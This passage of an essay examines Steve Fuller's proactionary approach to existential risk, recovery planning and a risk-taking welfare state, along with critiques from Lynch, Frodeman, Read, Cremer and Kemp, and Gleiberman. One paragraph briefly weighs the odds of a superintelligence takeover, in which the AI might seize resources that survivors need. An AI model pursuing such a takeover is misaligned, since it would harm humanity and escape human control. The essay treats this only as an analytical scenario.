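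Fuller's example is a rise in the earth's average temperature of at least two degrees by the end of the century. The question is then which groups, institutions and technologies are likely to survive or flourish in a warmer world, and which are not. Fuller says that those unlikely to survive are "ripe for entrepreneurial investment now", and that the purpose is not necessarily to stop the warming. In his view, a catastrophe breaks traditions and habits that are otherwise too hard to change, making room for something better.

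It is hard to tell whether the investors are supposed to help the endangered groups or replace them. Fuller says the benefit would come from removing some of the conditions to which these people and their practices were once well adapted, which sounds more like replacement. He also says that Halliburton, which rebuilds infrastructure in oil-rich regions after wars, practises precipitatory governance in its own "self-serving way". Who bears the losses is plainly a serious question here.

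Fuller also argues that innovation is a duty, and that failing to promote people's capacity for it is a form of negligence. He calls precipitatory governance an insurance policy against a backlash that might follow a major catastrophe. This is an odd kind of insurance, because it protects innovation from the public's reaction instead of protecting people from the catastrophe itself. If a new technology had just killed a large part of humanity, the survivors might have good reason to be wary of other new technologies.

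He defends the duty by saying that the harm a precaution prevents and the harm it causes by holding back science are "equally speculative", since both depend on what would have happened otherwise. Both do depend on that, but there can be much better evidence for one than for the other. Climate scientists can estimate the effects of further carbon emissions, while nobody can say much about the inventions that a limit on emissions might prevent.

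In *Innocent, Guilty or Reluctant Midwife?*, Pellizzoni (2019) doubts that European policy is the opposite of what Fuller wants. He thinks responsible innovation already follows the idea of precipitatory governance, because it invites everyone to share the decision and then its consequences.

### Asking people what they would lose

In 2016, Fuller is most interested in disasters that are "unknown unknowns", a phrase used by the former American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. He suggests looking for them by studying how separate trends in research and society, each harmless by itself, might interact. Social scientists would present such scenarios to experts and lay people and ask them what vital part of the "human condition", however they define it, would be lost.

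Once a researcher can describe a danger in a questionnaire, it is no longer an unknown unknown. The survey could still be worthwhile, because it would widen the range of dangers people think about and might show that they value different things from the experts. Fuller does not say how to settle such disagreements. He also seems to have changed his mind about whose values count. His 2015 test of success relied on the values people hold after a transition, but the survey would base innovation policy on what people care about now.

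Some recent work on artificial intelligence comes close to parts of this plan. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a survey of 386 technology experts, more than 160 of whom wrote detailed essays. Most called for a coordinated, institution-led effort to build resilience. Unlike Fuller's plan, the survey did not include a lay panel. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would estimate the cost of an imagined disaster, which is useful for insurance but does not identify what people would most need to replace.

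### Does recovery planning reduce existential risk?

Although Fuller presents his approach as an alternative to Bostrom's, it can serve Bostrom's aim of avoiding permanent ruin. The risk of that has two factors:

risk of permanent ruin = chance of a catastrophe × chance of no recovery

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 10 per cent chance that humanity would never recover from it. The risk of permanent ruin is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Halving either chance cuts that risk to 0.5 per cent. If halving the chance of no recovery is cheaper than halving the chance of a catastrophe, maxipok implies that the next pound should go to recovery planning.

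For people alive today, preventing a catastrophe is much better than planning to rebuild after it. If the catastrophe would kill a quarter of the world's eight billion people, a 10 per cent chance of it amounts to 200 million expected deaths. Halving that chance would prevent 100 million expected deaths. Better plans for rebuilding would save only people who would otherwise die in the aftermath.

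The two factors may also affect each other. RAND listed greater freedom in foreign policy among the benefits of civil defence, and a government that expects its country to survive a war may take more risks. If planning cuts the chance of no recovery to 5 per cent but overconfidence raises the chance of war to 20 per cent, the risk of permanent ruin is still 1 per cent, but a catastrophe is twice as likely. Kahn, however, expected preparedness to deter an attack.

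Fuller's method of planning for recovery is weakest against a takeover by a superintelligence, the case that prompted his first essay. It does very little to reduce the risk of permanent ruin. Suppose that a takeover has a 10 per cent chance of happening and that humanity would have only a 1 per cent chance of recovering. The risk of permanent ruin is then 9.9 per cent. Doubling the chance of recovery reduces it to 9.8 per cent, while halving the chance of a takeover reduces it to 4.95 per cent. Survivors of a war or a pandemic can rebuild without an opponent, but a superintelligence would still be there and might use the resources they needed.

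### Resilience research in the field

Existential risk researchers were already working on vulnerability when Fuller wrote. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, publish work that dates back to a Cambridge conference in 2016, the year of his second essay. They complain that the field has concentrated on single events that could kill everyone directly, and they borrow a formula from disaster studies:

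existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. If a volcanic eruption dims the sun, for example, the eruption is the hazard, reliance on a few staple crops is a vulnerability, and exposure depends on how much of the harvest grows where sunlight is reduced. Even if a government cannot stop the eruption, it can reduce vulnerability and exposure.

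Liu and colleagues call slow disasters "boring apocalypses" when they combine several problems, none of which would look existential alone. This is very close to Fuller's concern with how harmless trends interact. But they accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid, and they want law and policy to make societies less fragile. They do not suggest that a catastrophe would be an opportunity. Beard and Torres (2024) describe a third wave of existential risk studies, which came out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy.

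Interest in resilience to AI has since grown quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes a cycle of adaptation to complement efforts to control what AI systems can do. Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". Its title suggests that Fuller's complaint that the word is vague still applies. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) sets out an agenda for American critical infrastructure, where they say AI adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against its risks.

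In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Like Fuller, they are impatient with people who defend the status quo for its own sake. However, they think existing institutions are an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform, whereas Fuller hopes that a catastrophe, or the thought of one, will break the hold of established practices.

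## Exchanges with researchers and critics

Neither Bostrom nor Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist who worked with Bostrom at FHI for many years, seems to have published a reply to Fuller's essays or taken part in a recorded debate with him. Fuller did return to the institute's work at least once, in *Elise Bohan, Future Superhuman* (2023), a review for the journal *Prometheus* of a book by an FHI researcher. According to Fairer Disputations' *Elise Bohan*, Bohan was a senior research scholar at FHI and had written the first book-length history of transhumanism as a doctoral student.

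Bohan's views are much closer to Fuller's than Bostrom's are. According to UNSW Press's summary of Bohan's *Future Superhuman*, humanity is heading for a superhuman future or, if it blunders, extinction, and the only way out of its existential crises is "up". People will need more technology to protect themselves from engineered pathogens and unaligned AI, and may merge with some of it. Fuller also uses "up" for the proactionary side. He had complained that Bostrom left out cyborgs, but FHI evidently had room for Bohan, who included them.

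Other transhumanists argued with Fuller about politics. In an essay listed in a Philosophical Disquisitions podcast reading list (2016), Fuller wrote that ordinary people look like zombies to transhumanists. It caused much controversy on the IEET website, and Fuller said he had meant it ironically. The philosopher David Roden replied with the essay "Politics as Zombie Warfare".

The most detailed criticism of Fuller's view of risk comes from reviewers of his books. They say little about Bostrom and mostly ask who bears the losses when a risk goes wrong.

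### Who bears the losses

In *Social Epistemology Transformed* (2016), William Lynch, a historian at Wayne State University, objects to Fuller's use of theodicy, the branch of theology that tries to explain why God allows evil. Fuller values errors, and even evils, as learning experiences on the way to a just world. Lynch replies that this could excuse any amount of suffering. He expects that under Fuller's principles a few people would gain new powers, while chemical exposure or failed enhancements would damage the health of many others. This forecast leaves out the compensation that Fuller wants for the victims. Lynch prefers a precautionary and ecological approach that takes people's dependence on their bodies and surroundings seriously.

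Fuller replied in the same journal with *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference* (2016). He says that people can either prevent an error or let it happen and then use it. Ordinary learning involves letting an error happen once and preventing it the next time. He calls human progress a "bold hypothesis", Karl Popper's term for a theory that takes a large risk of being proved wrong. The longer humanity succeeds against the odds, he says, the more likely it is that we know what we are doing, even if we suffer several significant setbacks.

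But a run of survival is weak evidence of competence. A species that takes ten gambles, each with a 5 per cent chance of extinction, has a roughly 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving them all by luck alone, and if it fails, nobody is left to notice. Popper's scientist can also drop a refuted theory and try another, which is impossible when the hypothesis is the species itself.

Fuller's reply does not settle the question of fairness either. He says that compassion is not a virtue in itself and can do harm if it gives people a false sense of security "in the face of genuine existential risk". He thinks people who suffer should come to understand rationally that their plight serves a higher purpose, but he does not explain why they should be the ones to lose, which is what Lynch wanted to know.

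The philosopher Robert Frodeman, whose students questioned Fuller in the 2014 dialogue, raises the same problem about the industrial revolution. In *Blank and Pitiless*, a review of Fuller's 2019 book *Nietzschean Meditations* for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he takes Fuller to believe that industrialisation harmed many people but was worth it in hindsight. Frodeman doubts that the workers who died in the mills would have agreed to be martyrs for later generations.

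Frodeman also thinks Fuller underestimates the danger because he ignores the scale of modern technology. Since the atom bomb, people have had the means to destroy humanity, so it is little comfort that earlier societies recovered from their mistakes. His example is "gray goo", a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that eats all life on earth, a loss that would outweigh any later benefit. The example is far-fetched, but the argument applies to any technology that could kill everyone, such as an engineered virus.

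Frodeman also opposes the posthuman future that Bostrom wants to protect. He thinks transhumanism would be equally dire if it succeeded, because fragility and mortality are part of why people care for one another. In his view, a being without those limits would no longer be recognisably human, so reaching that future would mean the end of humanity.

In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, Matthew David, a sociologist, and Dora Meredith, who worked in innovation policy, point out that people have very unequal information about the risks they take. Fuller and Lipińska want everyone to be able to steer research by investing their money or their own bodies in it. But a company that tests a drug, for example, knows far more about it than the volunteers who swallow it, and a volunteer who has been told very little has hardly chosen to take the risk.

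Rick Searle, who had often criticised Fuller, finds *The Proactionary Imperative* more morally anchored than Fuller's earlier work but fears that its programme would turn citizens into lab rats. In *God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat*, on his blog Utopia or Dystopia, he says that Fuller and Lipińska assume rather than show that looser rules on human experiments would speed up medicine. He also finds almost nothing in the book about protecting children, who cannot consent for themselves.

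One solution is to let people opt out. Lynch (2021), in *Zombie Epistemology*, rejects any programme for the whole species and regards uploading a mind to a computer as a leap of faith comparable to belief in God. "Let those who believe do the work," he writes. This is reasonable for uploading, which mainly endangers the person who tries it, but not for a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, because people who had no part in the research can't opt out of the danger.

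Lynch is the only reviewer covered here who discusses Bostrom. He cites Bostrom's 2002 paper to remind transhumanists that their long-term plans depend on civilisation surviving, but he also thinks Fuller offers a useful perspective on Bostrom's "fixation" on extinction by intelligent machines. He adds that putting precaution into practice would itself require a proactionary social movement, because an industrial society built on fossil fuels cannot become sustainable without a great deal of innovation.

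### A welfare state for risk-takers

Fuller's answer to the problem of losses is his proactionary welfare state. In his 2014 article on the subject, he blames the philosopher John Rawls for the welfare state's cautious image. Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would want to ensure their position could not be too bad, even if this limited how well anyone could do. Fuller thinks fear rather than hope drives this approach to uncertainty.

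Fuller wants the state to encourage people to take risks comparable to those their ancestors took, but with better monitoring, public reporting of the results, and adequate compensation for anyone harmed. He would measure progress by how "freely and knowledgeably" people accept greater risk. This measure partly answers David and Meredith, since nobody can accept a risk knowledgeably without good information, but he does not say how the volunteers would get that information.

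Fuller would treat people who take risks differently from those who are merely harmed by them. He says that proactionaries want recognition for doing as much as they could with what they had, not protection from the worst consequences of their own actions. He wants people to treat even their own lives as negotiable, and to reward risk-takers in ways that keep their spirit alive. Utopia or Dystopia compares such rewards to the honour countries give soldiers who die in war.

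Fuller and Lipińska also propose that people who share a genetic condition should pool their resources and share the benefits of research on their genes. David and Meredith are unsure whether this would work. They find it odd to treat genes as intellectual property to keep them out of private hands, but they call the attempt to rethink fairness valuable.

Compensation can work well for limited harms. Suppose a new industrial process earns £10 billion and injures 1,000 bystanders, and £2 million each would compensate them adequately. The state can tax the process, pay out £2 billion, and leave society £8 billion better off. Fuller's example is the car, whose early opponents were right that it would pollute the air. Catalytic converters and tighter laws later dealt with the worst of the pollution. But this was possible because the damage built up gradually and plenty of people survived to fix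 it.

### When nobody is left to compensate

Compensation requires a victim or an heir to receive the money and a state that can still pay it. A war that killed half the population would leave a vast number of claims and very little money to pay them. Extinction would leave no claimants and no state, and the risk-takers would have no legacy because nobody would be left to remember them.

The promise of compensation also stops deterring recklessness long before that point. If a company worth £10 billion risks causing £1 trillion of damage, it can lose at most £10 billion, so it has a financial reason to worry about only 1 per cent of the harm.

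A state could get round some of this by charging for the risk in advance, though Fuller does not suggest it. Suppose that it values a life at £2 million, and that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The charge would be

8 billion × £2 million × 1/1,000,000 = £16 billion

or £2 for each person, who could spend it while still alive. For a 10 per cent chance of extinction, however, the charge would be £200,000 per person, or £1,600 trillion in total, which is more than ten times what the whole world produces in a year. Even the smaller charge depends on an estimate of the probability, and Fuller dismisses such estimates as speculative. It also gives nothing to future generations, and a person who receives £2 has not thereby agreed to the experiment.

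Fuller compares humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably" and learns from each loss. This comparison suggests a better rule, which is to turn down a bet, even one with an excellent average return, if a single loss would end the game. Suppose a bet triples the stake with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise loses it. A gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row has an expected fortune of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 times the original sum, but the chance of having anything left is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A gambler who stakes a fifth of the fortune each time and wins six of the ten bets ends up with 1.4⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about three times the original sum.

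Rupert Read, a philosopher on the precautionary side, names Fuller in *Precaution vs Promethean* as an able representative of the opposing "Promethean" camp. Read also says that it is wrong to gamble where our whole future is at stake, but he would apply his precautionary principle only in a limited set of contexts. In *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle’s “Knowing and Acting”* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues 2013), Lipińska grants that there is a strong case for similarities in how the two camps assess risks and avoid recklessness.

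Read and Fuller still disagree about which gambles could ruin everyone. Read counts genetically modified crops among them, which seems excessive. Fuller thinks people are too weak to destroy themselves, so he considers almost any loss survivable. His welfare state depends on that belief, because it could not help anyone if he is wrong.

### Fuller among the critics of the field

Other critics think existential risk research is already too transhumanist. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp describe a "techno-utopian approach" in which failing to realise humanity's potential value counts as an existential catastrophe. On this view, people have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a failure, by exceptional actions if necessary. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that not everyone in the field accepts every part of the approach, but they find much of it in the most widely read work.

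A society that lived contentedly for a million years with roughly today's technology and then died out would count as permanent stagnation under Bostrom's definition, although many people would call it a success. Cremer and Kemp are right that his definition includes a particular view of what the future is for. Fuller shares much of that view, so a change that made the field more acceptable to him would probably make it worse in their eyes.

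In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. In this account, the libertarian transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s were openly enthusiastic about technology, and by the late 1990s their reputation had become a liability. Bostrom, Hughes, Pearce and others founded more respectable organisations. In a 2002 strategy document, Hughes advised transhumanists to win support by committing to safety and fairness. Some of them then began to stress the dangers of advanced technologies while still calling for people to build them. Gleiberman calls this "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws early to protect it from attack.

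The Hughes document is good evidence that some transhumanists saw a political advantage in talking about safety. It does not show that their fears were insincere, since anyone who expected a disaster would talk about safety too. "Trojan horse" is also a strange description of Bostrom's work on existential risk, because he published his 2002 paper in a transhumanist journal and included the goal of realising humanity's potential in his definition of the term.

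Gleiberman also discusses Bostrom's 2003 argument about delay, which helps explain how the field can look both too transhumanist and too cautious. Bostrom calculates that colonising the local group of galaxy clusters one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives, but he concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because a catastrophe could prevent colonisation altogether. If the colonies would otherwise flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of the total, which is no worse than one extra percentage point of extinction risk. On this argument, an extremely ambitious transhumanist goal justifies waiting a very long time if that makes extinction less likely.

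Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise the goal of a posthuman future, while Fuller mainly criticises the field's patience in pursuing it. Gleiberman criticises the way the field wins support. All three criticisms could be true of the same researcher, who might want a posthuman future, care much more about reaching it safely than soon, and find that warnings about extinction attract donors.

Fuller and Gleiberman disagree about the field's effect on technology. Fuller says it has encouraged people to consider halting AI research, while Gleiberman thinks it helps get the same technologies built. Yudkowsky's career is hard to fit into Gleiberman's account. In 2002 his institute was asking for donations to create superintelligence as a cure for poverty and disease, but he now campaigns for a ban on building it. Bostrom fits the account better, since he still wants superintelligence and argues against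 a ban. So does Bohan, who treats the risk of extinction as a reason to develop more technology.
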